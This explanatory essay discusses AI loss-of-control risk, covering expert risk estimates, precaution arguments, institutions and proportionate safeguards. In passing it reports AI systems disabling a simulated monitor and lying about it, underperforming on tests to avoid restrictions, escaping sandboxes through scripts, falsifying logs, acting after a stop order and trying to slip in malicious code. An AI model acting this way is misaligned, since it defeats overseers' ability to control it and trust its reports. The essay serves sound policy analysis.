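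If AI remains only a capable assistant, the median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If AI can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical work by 2030, the median estimates were 1%, 5% and 10%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that both optimists and pessimists thought faster progress would leave society less time to adapt. They disagreed about how likely a disaster was to become that large, with some expecting smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first.

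An expert in this panel who gives 2% by 2100 may still expect AI to do serious harm. The median expert also gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, which would kill far fewer people than a takeover could.

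### Why can't people just compare the percentages?

| Source of the estimate | Estimate | Event | Period | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, December 2024 | 10–20% | Human extinction | 30 years | None given |
| Amodei, September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | None given |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | 10 years | None given |
| Christiano, September 2026 | 15% | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | 3 years | Allows for likely responses |
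| Christiano, November 2026 | About 50% | AI takeover | None given | Developers build as fast as they can |
| AI Impacts' researchers, December 2024 | 10% (median) | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | None given | None given |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, mid-2026 | 2% (median) | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | By 2100 | Slow progress |
| The same experts | 10% (median) | Same | By 2100 | Rapid progress by 2030 |

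The two medians of 10% are about different events, so they don't show agreement. If an AI system took over and kept everybody alive and comfortable, AI Impacts' event would have happened but the Forecasting Research Institute's would not. If an AI-designed virus killed a billion people and the survivors rebuilt their countries, only the Forecasting Research Institute's event would have happened.

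The period a forecast covers matters just as much. Christiano gives a 15% risk over three years, which would become about 42% over ten years if the yearly risk stayed constant. He never claimed this, and he expects the risk to rise during the three years. He gives 4% for the first year, which implies about 11.5% over the next two if the first year passes safely. The risk could also fall later if people solved the alignment problem.

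Risk estimates also depend on how people are expected to respond. Two experts might agree that AI would be very dangerous if nobody acted, but one might expect governments to act in time and so give a much lower number. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study with 272 participants, addressed this by asking experts to estimate harm over five years under two scenarios, one of which assumed pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Two estimates are much more useful to a government than a single figure, because the gap between them shows how much good the experts think those efforts would do.

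Small changes in a question's wording can affect forecasts. Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts put a 50% chance on machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked instead about the automation of every occupation, they gave a date of 2098. Occupations consist of tasks, so it's hard to see why automating them all should take 56 years longer, and AI Impacts couldn't fully explain the gap. Quoting only one of these dates therefore gives an incomplete account of what the researchers said.

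### What does 15% mean when nothing like it has happened before?

A weather forecaster who often gives a 15% chance of rain can check her forecasts by seeing whether it rained on about 15% of those days. Estimates of the chance of losing control of the world to AI can't be checked this way, because it has never happened and might well happen only once.

Here a probability expresses how confident somebody is. When Christiano says 15%, he means roughly that a catastrophe would surprise him as much as drawing a red ball from a bag of 100 balls, 15 of which are red. He says his figures express his "subjective beliefs", and he doesn't claim to have "a model that produces precise or stable estimates".

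Waiting won't settle the matter quickly either. Suppose someone can't choose between Christiano's 15% and a sceptic's 1%, and so gives each estimate a 50% chance of being right. After three years without a catastrophe, the chance they give Christiano's estimate should fall only to about 46%, because he also thought a catastrophe unlikely. The sceptic therefore couldn't claim in 2029 to have been proved right. Changes in AI systems over those three years, such as whether developers learn to stop them from cheating, would be better evidence than the absence of a catastrophe.

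Numerical estimates are still useful. "There is a serious risk" could mean 1% or 60%, so two people can agree with the sentence without noticing that they disagree about the risk. Numbers also make inconsistencies easier to spot. Someone who gives a 10% chance of extinction within a decade and a 5% chance of extinction this century has made a mistake, and anyone can point it out without knowing the true risk.

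Agreement on a figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Hinton, Hubinger and Nanda all mention 10%, which is also the median researcher's answer. The study of language models put AI Impacts' question to 241 models from 33 developers and got 10% as well. But the models learned from human writing, including many articles that quote the experts, so they are probably repeating the number to some extent. People also repeat each other's numbers, and 10% is a convenient round number for anyone who thinks a risk is fairly small but far too large to ignore.

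### Have forecasters been right about AI so far?

AI Impacts has surveyed researchers on when machines will have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. Their answer moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. Nobody can check these forecasts yet, because all the dates are in the future. But if researchers were using the evidence well, new evidence should push the date later about as often as earlier. Three moves in the same direction suggest that they kept underestimating progress. This isn't strong evidence, because if earlier and later moves were equally likely, all three would be earlier one time in eight, and different researchers answered each survey.

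Shorter-term forecasts suggest the same thing. Cotra of METR admitted in March that she had underestimated AI progress again. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that thousands of researchers surveyed in late 2023 gave, in aggregate, at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch without help. By late 2025, Anthropic claimed that Claude had built a whole workplace chat app. This suggests that the researchers weren't wildly optimistic, though an early success of this kind wouldn't make their forecast wrong.

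This record is mostly about what AI can do, so it is relevant to whether agents could outmanoeuvre people, but it is very weak evidence about whether agents will have bad goals or whether people will catch them. A researcher who underestimated how soon AI would program well may still overestimate the chance of disaster, and no one has a track record of predicting AI catastrophes.

Forecasts about governments are hard to score because the result can depend on the exact wording of the question. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models, so forecasters who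 expected governments to start intervening soon get no credit for it, even though they were right.

### What does the public think?

YouGov polled 1,770 American adults about AI for Yahoo News in October 2025. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63% that it would become too advanced for people to control. At least one in ten Americans therefore seems to expect people to lose control of AI but survive, a possibility that tends to be left out of arguments about extinction.

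The Forecasting Research Institute's public panel seems much less worried. In mid-2026 its members gave a 35% chance that, by the end of 2050, AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. It seems odd that most Americans consider the end of humanity likely while the panel doubts that AI will cause even one event of this far smaller size.

The questions probably explain much of the gap, though different people also took part. YouGov's respondents chose a phrase, and "somewhat likely" can mean 20% to one person and 70% to another. Their question set no deadline, so someone thinking of the year 2500 could agree. The institute's panel had to give a probability for a specific event by a specific date. The 53% is a share of people, while the 35% is a probability, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

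On that institute's question, the public was much less worried than the experts, who gave 62%, or the superforecasters, who gave 70%. The public is less worried because it expects less from AI in general. Portfolio cites an earlier finding from the same panel that the public expected slower progress than the experts in 71% of forecasts. But the public is more pessimistic about AI's overall effect. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 56% of AI experts but only 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years. These views are compatible, since a person can expect AI to be less powerful than its developers claim and still expect to be worse off because of it.

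### Worry, speed and priorities

Being worried about AI doesn't necessarily mean wanting slower development, or caring more about AI than about rent. In AI Impacts' survey of researchers, about half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly bad. But when respondents were asked which global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. The share who wanted a much slower pace rose from 5% to 9% in a year. There was more agreement on safety research, which 72% wanted more of.

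A worried researcher can have good reasons for not wanting to slow down. She may expect a less careful country to take the lead, or think that AI will cure enough diseases to be worth the risk. Her high estimate of the risk therefore doesn't show that she supports a pause.

The researchers also worried more about misinformation and manipulation than about loss of control. Looking ahead thirty years, 83% had substantial or extreme concern about AI making false information easier to spread, 77% about large-scale manipulation of public opinion, and 46% about a powerful AI with badly set goals. In another study, over 4,000 AI researchers named their main concern in their own words, and only 3% named existential risk. The 46% and 3% figures can both be accurate, because people may well worry about a risk when they see it on a list but not think of it first.

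The same applies to the public. Neither of YouGov's two questions included a choice between AI safety and lower prices or more jobs, so the 53% doesn't show how many votes the issue would sway. In the same poll, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful, and SmarterArticles asks how believing that AI may cause extinction affects people who keep using it. Holding that belief while using chatbots isn't much of a contradiction, because one person giving them up doesn't make extinction any less likely.

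The July incidents may have changed some minds, but the surveys before and after them aren't comparable enough to tell. The publication Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, and nearly 40% wanted to slow down development of the most advanced systems, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) apparently describes the same survey but reports that more than half wanted to slow or stop development.

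That is higher than the 34% who preferred a slower pace in AI Impacts' survey. But Cybernews asked a different question of a much smaller group of 103 people, so random error alone is nearly ten percentage points either way. About 64% thought it somewhat or very plausible that self-improving AI could become a major risk to humanity within five years, yet almost half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. To measure an incident's effect, pollsters would need to have asked similar people the same question shortly before it and again afterwards.

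### Do people change their minds when they learn more?

Most people who answer a poll about AI haven't spent long thinking about the question. A deliberative poll is meant to show what they would think if they had. The organisers survey a random sample of people, give them balanced information, let them question experts and talk it over, and then ask them the same questions again. A citizens' assembly is similar, but it usually ends with recommendations.

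*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) covers a less demanding exercise, an event at Harvard whose audience chose to come. Before it began, the typical audience member put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at 40% to 60%, compared with a median of 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. The organisers had also added a note about "unimpeded" AI development, which may have raised the answers, and AI had advanced a good deal since the 2023 survey. The most important limitation is that the audience was not randomly selected. People who choose to attend an event about AI risk are probably already more worried than most, so their response to the arguments is a poor guide to how someone who had never thought about the subject would respond.

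## Should society weigh these risks deliberately when nobody can measure the odds?

Nobody can measure the chance that people will lose control of AI, but somebody still has to decide how quickly to develop it and what AI agents may do. At present, AI companies make most of those decisions. If society weighed the risk deliberately, people outside the companies would compare the likely harms and benefits, hear from those who would suffer the harm, and reach a decision they could later change. They might decide to slow development or conclude that the benefits justify speeding it up.

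### Why not leave it to the companies?

Every driver puts pedestrians at some risk without asking them. Most people accept this, partly because an elected council sets the speed limit, pedestrians can vote for a lower one, and a driver who hits somebody has to pay for it. Hugging Face had no such say in how OpenAI ran its test in July.

Companies also have poor incentives, even when their managers are decent people. Imagine a test that would earn a company $2 billion but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The average damage is $10 billion, so unless the test brings everyone else at least $8 billion in benefits, society is better off without it. But a company worth $1 trillion can't lose more than that, so its own average loss is only $1 billion and the test is a good bet for its shareholders. The prisoner's dilemma between AI companies adds to the pressure to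 run such tests.

Some of the harm may also be permanent. A town council that postpones demolishing an old theatre can still demolish it next year, but it can't undo a demolition. If the councillors expect to learn something useful in the meantime, such as the cost of repairing the roof, they have a reason to wait even if they lean towards demolition.

Waiting for clear evidence of harm can make a technology harder to control, as David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. This is now called Collingridge's dilemma. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar "evidence dilemma" for governments. Officials who act too early may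 entrench rules that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive data, the harm may come first.

Dependence on AI can begin quickly. Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after a few months of AI-assisted diagnosis. If their hospital then found a fault in the software, it would have to switch the software off and rely on doctors who had become slightly worse at detecting tumours without it.

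Collingridge recommended choosing technologies that people can correct cheaply when they turn out badly, rather than relying on better forecasting, which he didn't think would solve the problem. Daniel's company could have followed this advice by keeping a clerk who knew how to pay suppliers without the agent.

### Three rules for deciding without the odds

Priya and Tom, who disagreed about the five premises, must advise their government on whether a company should train a much more powerful model now or wait a year. For each option, they could multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results, then choose the option with the highest total, or expected value. This method treats benefits and harms alike, and it works even with rough probabilities if every plausible figure favours the same option.

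The rule becomes unreliable when the possible loss is enormous. Suppose a disaster would mean losing a billion units and waiting a year means losing one. Then even reducing the chance of disaster by one in a hundred million is worth ten units, so by the rule Priya and Tom should wait. But nobody can tell a reduction that small from none at all, so anyone who can imagine a big enough disaster could use this reasoning to stop almost anything.

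The precautionary principle requires less calculation. Under the version that governments adopted in the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Priya and Tom would still need some estimate of what a year's wait achieves to judge whether it is cost-effective. Stronger versions, like Benanti's rule for superintelligence, put the burden of proof on the developer.

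A third rule, maximin, ignores probabilities and picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Under this rule, waiting is the better choice if the worst result of training now is extinction and the worst result of waiting is a year of lost income. The economist John Harsanyi objected in 1975 that someone who took maximin seriously could never cross a street, because a car might hit him. The rule may also give no answer here, because a rival could train the same model during the year, so waiting might end in extinction too.

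The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends a narrower use of maximin in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). He would apply it only when people have no reliable probabilities, when some options could end in disaster, and when people care little about gains beyond the result they can guarantee. AI seems to meet the first two conditions but not the third, because someone with a fatal illness that AI might help cure cares a great deal about the gains. So maximin gives little support for stopping all AI research, but more for a two-month safety test, because people would give up much less.

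### Precaution has victims too

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known case against strong precaution in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued that a rule against taking any serious risk forbids everything, including the precaution itself, because delay and regulation also carry risks. People easily overlook these risks, as when they notice a patient harmed by a new drug but not one who died while regulators were still testing a drug that would have saved her.

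Suppose a treatment that AI helps design would save 40,000 people a year. If a one-year pause in AI development delays the treatment by a year, 40,000 people die. If the pause also cuts the chance of an event that kills eight billion people by 0.001 percentage points, it saves 80,000 lives on average, twice as many as are lost to the delay. But the 40,000 deaths are close to certain, while nobody could check whether the pause reduced the other risk by 0.001 points or not at all.

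Sunstein's critics accept that precautions do harm but don't think this defeats the precautionary principle. The philosopher Daniel Steel argues in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) that people should apply the same standard to the precaution as to the danger, and reject any version of the principle that would forbid the precautions it calls for. Sunstein supports a narrower principle for catastrophes of unknown probability, as long as people also weigh the downsides of preventing them. The remaining disagreement is largely about how much harm a particular delay would do.

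The effect of a delay depends on which AI work is delayed. The United Nations panel's July report describes an AI program that has helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for an eye disease caused by diabetes and, together with follow-up care, has saved thousands from blindness. The program does one task and doesn't need a frontier model, so a pause on frontier models would not have stopped it. A pause would be more likely to delay research by general-purpose agents, which might eventually produce much larger medical gains but has less of a track record.

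### What is a year's delay worth?

If a year's delay would do society 1 unit of harm and an irreversible loss of control would do 200, cutting the chance of that loss by one percentage point prevents 2 units of harm on average. The delay is therefore worthwhile if it cuts the chance by more than half a percentage point. Priya and Tom can use this rule without agreeing on the total risk, because a fall from 33% to 32% is worth as much as a fall from 3% to 2%.

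| What happens during the year | Cost of delay | Cut in the chance of loss | Average loss avoided | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone waits and learns something useful | 1 | 2 points | 4 | Gain of 3 |
| Everyone waits and learns nothing | 1 | None | 0 | Loss of 1 |
| Rivals don't wait | 1 | 0.4 points | 0.8 | Loss of 0.2 |
| Everyone waits and learns, but delay costs ten times as much | 10 | 2 points | 4 | Loss of 6 |

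The first row could describe a year of testing. If there is a 4% chance that the next model would cause the loss, and a year of tests would expose half of such models, the chance falls to 2%, provided the company doesn't use a model that fails. If it would use the model anyway, the second row applies, because knowledge gained during a delay helps only if it can change what people do.

People could also use the year to prepare. In the lectures he published with Wiblin, Christiano says we should probably slow down now because that would allow time to build the security and governance needed to stop later, when stopping matters most. Even if nobody learned anything about how models behave, the year could still be worthwhile if it ended with inspectors able to enforce a pause.

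If rivals don't wait, most of the danger remains. In the example, the cut in risk shrinks to 0.4 points, too little to justify the delay. Society might also give up less by waiting, because customers could use the rivals' models, and if it gave up only half a unit, the delay would be worth it again. But if the rivals were less careful and took the lead, the chance of loss could rise, and the delay would do harm even if society gave up nothing by waiting.

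If the delay costs 10 units, it has to cut the risk by more than five percentage points to be worthwhile. Anyone who puts the total risk below 5% would have to reject the delay, even if it eliminated the risk.

The figure of 200 is just as open to dispute. Someone who counts all future generations might choose 200,000, so a cut of 0.0005 points would be enough. Someone who expects people to recover most of what they lost might choose 20, so the cut would have to be five points. People are also likely to learn more in the first year of a delay than in the fifth, so a good argument for a one-year delay doesn't necessarily justify a five-year one.

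### Does catastrophe crowd out present harms?

Some critics object that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from people AI is already hurting. The UN panel, for example, cites an estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries have had their images turned into sexual deepfakes. A parliament that has time for only one AI bill this year may have to choose between protecting those children and inspecting frontier models.

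Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this objection in *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*. In survey experiments with more than 10,000 people, reading about catastrophic risks made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which still concerned them more. This is good evidence about public opinion, but the experiments didn't cover how legislators spend their limited time.

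Some measures help with both present harms and rarer dangers. A law that requires companies to report serious incidents could cover an agent that breaks into a hospital's computers as well as a chatbot that encourages a teenager to kill himself. A limit on the computing power used for training would not help the teenager. When two proposals compete for the same time, the certainty of the present harm is a good reason to deal with it first. But if that reason always prevailed, the rarer danger would never be addressed, because there will always be some present harm.

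### Would restraint hand the lead to China?

Peter Thiel raised this objection to Pope Leo's encyclical in September. "The Communist Party of China is not going to listen to the pope," he said (Constantin, 2026, *Peter Thiel says Pope Leo’s call to regulate AI helps China*). Because Americans might listen, Thiel called the Pope a "useful idiot" for the Party, though he allowed that this might be too harsh (AGI, 2026, *Thiel attacca il Papa sull'IA*). According to the Israeli news site Srugim, he argued that Americans and Europeans would adopt limits and safety procedures that slow their companies down, while China would continue at full speed.

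This argument, the third row of the table, is strong against a long halt by one country alone but weaker against short delays. If American companies are eight months ahead, a two-month safety test leaves them six months ahead. Their lead also seems large enough for a short delay, since the UN panel reports that in 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters and China had 15%. But computing power is only a rough measure of a lead, and a government that feared losing a war might not want to give up even two months. Thiel's objection is most persuasive about AI weapons, which, according to AGI, are the encyclical's main target for binding limits.

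President Trump's claim that whoever wins AI wins depends on the winner being able to control what it has built. If an American company lost control of its most powerful agents, its lead over China would not help much. The Chinese government has the same reason to be careful. Two of the UN panel's 40 members are from China. They serve as individuals, so their support for the panel's findings doesn't commit Beijing to anything, but it suggests that Chinese experts can take the problem seriously without the Pope urging them to.

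### Is the risk too speculative?

People should not have to stop work over a disaster that someone has only imagined, and a sceptic can fairly ask for a plausible mechanism and some sign that it operates. By that standard, the case for worrying about AI agents is much stronger than it was in 2009. According to Hindustan Times, Stuart Russell said in November that "significant loss of control events" were already happening. He said OpenAI's agents had taken over a large part of the company's own computing infrastructure, and that similar events could easily occur in financial markets.

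But as Lianhe Zaobao's *AI会否失控毁灭人类？* points out, one break-in is still far from a permanent loss of control, and nobody can estimate the odds of the worst outcome from one break-in.

The benefits of AI are speculative too. The UN panel found that forecasts of its effect on the economy differ by a factor of ten or more. Cautious forecasters expect it to raise productivity by less than 1% over ten years, others expect it to make the economy 5% to 7% larger, and in one scenario of full automation, output grows tenfold while wages collapse. Anyone who dismisses the danger because nobody can measure it should be equally doubtful of claims to know what a year's delay would cost.

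Britain's AI Security Institute has shown how a public body can express a worry without overstating it. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham quoted a letter from the institute on 30 November. In it, the institute said it was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them.

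### Can public bodies do the weighing?

Burnham wants the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to agree on AI when Britain hosts its summit in November 2027, but he admits the world can't wait that long. By then companies may have replaced today's models several times. The UN panel also warns of "regulatory capture", in which public bodies can end up serving the industry they are supposed to watch. It notes that private companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025 and that government experts mostly see the test results developers choose to share.

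Societies have tried several ways of weighing new technologies, with mixed results.

The United States Congress set up the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to give it independent advice. A board with equal numbers from both parties oversaw the office, which made it harder for either party to control. Its staff explained the likely effects of each option and left the choice to Congress. In 1984 it published a paper on President Reagan's plan for a space-based shield against nuclear missiles, which concluded that a near-perfect shield was too remote a prospect to guide national policy, but the government kept funding the plan. The office produced around 750 reports, but critics complained that they often arrived too late for the vote they were meant to inform, and in 1995 a new Republican majority cut off its funding. The office stayed fairly independent, but it couldn't make politicians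 follow its advice, and it depended on them for funding.

Denmark gave ordinary people a larger role. From 1987 the Danish Board of Technology held consensus conferences, in which around 15 citizens spent two weekends preparing, questioned experts in public, and wrote a report they could all accept. The first was about genetic engineering in industry and agriculture, and parliament afterwards left genetic engineering of animals out of a national research programme. Few citizens' panels have had such a direct effect. The conferences suited questions about what people were willing to accept, which experts can't answer for them. But 15 volunteers can't represent a country well, and the Danish state stopped funding the board after about 25 years.

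The UN's AI panel is modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, founded in 1988. For the climate panel's reports, scientists review the published research and governments approve the summary line by line. This is slow, but it makes it hard for a government to reject the findings later. The climate panel's first report, in 1990, helped bring about an international climate treaty two years later. The panel largely settled whether people were warming the planet, but governments still put off doing much about it, and yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than half since the treaty.

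Biologists acted much faster in the 1970s. They voluntarily paused some genetic experiments in 1974, as Lianhe Zaobao recounts. After the Asilomar meeting a year later, official guidelines matched safety measures to the level of risk. American officials later relaxed their guidelines as the experiments turned out to be safer than people had feared, so the pause didn't become a permanent ban. But few laboratories could do the work and hardly anyone was making money from it yet, whereas AI companies have shareholders to satisfy.

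None of these bodies was both fast and powerful. The UN's AI panel has at least been faster than the climate panel it was modeled on. Its members wrote their first report in about six weeks and published a brief on the Hugging Face break-in two months after OpenAI disclosed it. The fear of capture is harder to answer, but leaving the decision to the companies doesn't avoid the problem, because they would be judging their own products.

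### What did the two expert reports conclude about control?

Bengio and colleagues published the International AI Safety Report in February 2026, with guidance from more than 100 experts. They concluded that current systems lacked the abilities for a severe loss of control, which they define as one that would be extremely costly or impossible to reverse. Agents still lost track of long tasks and couldn't reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computers for copies of themselves.

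Researchers found early signs of abilities relevant to loss of control in laboratories. Models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" switched off a simulated monitoring system and then gave false accounts of what they had done. Others scored lower than usual on ability tests when researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions. Some experts considered extinction a plausible outcome, while others thought that AI would never become capable enough or that monitoring would catch the problem.

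The UN panel was less reassuring in July, finding that people lack reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems and that nobody can guarantee that agents will follow instructions. It also said that putting a human reviewer at every step doesn't automatically improve the result, so it would use people where a task is uncertain, depends heavily on context or requires ethical judgement.

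In September the panel went further in a brief on the Hugging Face break-in, described in the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Researchers had long warned of three conditions for loss of control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allow it. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, said all three had now come together in a real system. The panel didn't predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat the uncertainty as evidence that people will stay in control.

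Most of the apparent contradiction between this and the February report comes from dates and definitions. Bengio and colleagues considered only evidence published before December 2025, more than seven months before the break-in, and wrote about losses of control that people might never reverse. The UN panel's brief defines loss of control as any situation in which people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system.

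The two bodies also overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from two separate groups. Bengio chaired the February report as well, and at least two other members of the UN panel advised on it. But two sceptics of the takeover argument, Narayanan and Kapoor, also contributed to the February report.

Maria Ressa, the journalist who co-chairs the UN panel with Bengio, called its July findings "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because all 40 members had to be able to accept them. That is a fair description of how committees work, but a member who thought the danger was negligible would have had as much trouble getting that view into the report as one who thought disaster was likely.

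The International AI Safety Report makes no specific policy recommendations, and the UN panel has to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. At the July launch, a reporter asked why the panel hadn't said whether an international body should examine new models before release. Ressa admitted that the answer might sound like "a cop-out". According to the UN transcript, Bengio explained that recommendations would politicise the panel's work and damage its ability to provide scientific evidence. The climate panel has kept its credibility in much the same way.

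The rule is hard to follow in practice. In its own report, the panel calls AI agents a change that "demands action" and lists areas where governments need to prepare, which is close to advice. The rule doesn't apply to the secretary-general, António Guterres, who warned in a United Nations press release (2026) that "the cost of waiting is rising" and urged leaders to act without delay.

The UN panel also cannot study military AI, because the General Assembly limited it to civilian matters. Its findings therefore don't cover the weapons that worried the Pope or the area where governments have most reason to fear falling behind. For civilian AI, the panel thinks most of the necessary policy tools already exist and that governments now have to work out how to apply them.

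## What would a proportionate public response involve?

Even if governments already have most of the tools they need, they must still choose the right one for each system. European courts judge many restrictions by their proportionality, and the same test is useful here. It requires that a measure work, that no milder measure would work equally well, and that the benefit justify the burden it imposes.

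Requiring a person to approve every step an AI agent takes would be disproportionate for Maria's booking agent. She would soon click yes without reading, a limit on payments and messages would protect her better, and she would lose most of the time the agent saves her. The same rule might be sensible for an agent that adjusts drug doses in a hospital.

The proportionate response to a system depends mostly on five things: its autonomy (how much it does without a person), its access (what it can reach), how much harm it could do, whether anyone could reverse that harm, and how easily people would detect it.

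### Applying the five facts to three systems

Tondapu's *Is AI slipping beyond human control?* describes a personal assistant that starts by reading a calendar and suggesting meeting times. Later its owner lets it move appointments, send emails, book travel and use payment details. Each permission makes the assistant more useful and its mistakes more serious, even if the underlying model never changes. A law based only on the model would not account for the risk these permissions add.

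A bank's agent might make two million payments a day for customers. If it gets one payment in 10,000 wrong, staff have 200 errors a day to find and correct. If a faulty update makes the agent pay everything twice, the bank could have two million errors by evening, and it may never recover money that dishonest recipients have already withdrawn.

A frontier model in training may be as dangerous as the bank's agent, even though it has no customers. It can work for days with tools that write and run programs, and nobody yet knows everything it can do.

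| | Calendar assistant | Bank's payment agent | Frontier model in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Suggests times, and Maria decides | Pays without asking, within limits | Works alone for hours or days |
| Access | One calendar | Customers' accounts | The developer's computers, perhaps the internet |
| Severity | A missed meeting | Losses for many customers at once | Unknown, possibly enormous |
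| Reversibility | Easy | Partial | Doubtful if a copy gets out |
| Ease of detection | Maria notices that day | Good, if staff compare payments with bills | Poor |
| Proportionate measures | Limited permissions and an undo button | Spending limits, a tested stop, incident reports, independent checks | All of the bank's measures, plus outside evaluators, a safety case and a pause with stated triggers |

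Turning the five facts into scores and averaging them would be a mistake. A system that scores 5 out of 5 for severity and 1 for everything else averages 1.8, which is lower than a system that scores 2 throughout. The Reserve Bank of India, the country's central bank, warns banks about this in its draft *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026*, published in June. Under the draft, a bank would sort its models into risk tiers, and a model that matters a great deal to the business couldn't drop to a low tier just because it was simple.

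### Permissions, logs and a stop that works

India is preparing to let AI agents make small payments without a person's approval on UPI, the country's instant-payment network, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India Preparing Framework to Let AI Agents Make Small UPI Payments* (2026). Sakhuja's *When AI starts spending, India needs a new grammar of consent* proposes that customers limit what an agent can pay for, how much it can spend, how long its permission lasts and which merchants it can use. Under such limits, an agent allowed to spend ₹3,000 (a little over $30) a week on groceries couldn't buy headphones, even from the same website.

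The program around the model has to enforce these limits. SC Media's *AI agents need boundaries they can’t override* argues that an agent should never gain authority because it has concluded that an action would help with its task. It recommends passwords that cover one task and expire, and human approval for payments. Even strict permissions can fail. The commentary mentions seven cases in which coding agents escaped their sandboxes because trusted software outside the sandbox acted on what they produced. For example, an agent that can't delete files might write a script that deletes them, and a backup program might later run it.

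Logs are cheap to keep and useful when something has gone wrong. Sakhuja wants them to record what the customer asked for, how the agent understood it and why it paid. A record that ₹1,850 went to a shop isn't enough to settle whether the agent was allowed to choose that shop. The company also has to keep its logs where agents can't change them, since some of the agents in July experimented with falsifying theirs.

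A reliable stop button is hard to build. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* describes a hypothetical case in which an operator suspends a military system's authority to redirect shipments. The screen confirms the order, but a second agent, which had taken over part of the work, keeps sending changes through another service. The article proposes a standard under which people must be able to prevent, interrupt or contain an unauthorised action in the time the task allows, and should have to demonstrate this under stress.

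India may be about to create a similar gap. In November the RBI proposed a "stop switch" that would let customers block money from leaving their accounts, but existing payment mandates and standing instructions would continue (Panda, 2026, *RBI looks to arm customers with a 'stop switch' for digital payments*). If banks treat an agent's authority as a standing instruction, the agent could keep making payments after the customer pressed the switch. Sakhuja wants customers to be able to cancel an agent's authority everywhere from one place, which would close the gap.

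These measures pass all three tests for most business software, and the calendar assistant needs nothing stronger. They are just as necessary for a frontier model in training but less dependable, because the model may find a way out that its developers don't know about.

### Reporting incidents and letting outsiders test

Aviation shows how much people can learn from near misses. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA, and the regulator generally doesn't punish pilots for unintentional violations they report promptly. Under the RBI's draft, banks would also review near misses as well as incidents.

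California's Senate Bill 53 has a much higher threshold. Loss of control over a frontier model counts as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so it probably wouldn't have qualified on that ground. The law does have a separate category for some models that deceive their developers to get around controls. Still, a threshold this high excludes incidents that could serve as warnings before anyone is hurt.

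People can report a loss of control only if they notice it. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that people's ability to detect a loss of control hasn't kept up with what AI can do.

Outside testers can find some problems before customers do. In an evaluation that Britain's AI Security Institute reported in August, agents took unauthorised actions on the internet in 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to support the change, but a human volunteer rejected it. The test itself created the risk, because the institute had deliberately allowed internet access. But the institute was also monitoring the agents, and after noticing unusual data transfers, it ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour, Eurasia Review reports.

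Good testing takes time, and evaluators may be getting less of it. The New Indian Express' *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire* says the institute's testing period before a release has reportedly shrunk from five weeks to five days. Testers can run many copies of a model at once, but people still have to read the results, think of explanations and test them.

In June, the United States asked developers for a month of early access to advanced models. An earlier draft of the executive order had asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The process is voluntary. In September, a group of advocates asked the White House to publish its framework (ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)). Until people can read the framework, they can't tell whether a model that passed the review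 met a strict standard.

### Making the developer argue that a system is safe

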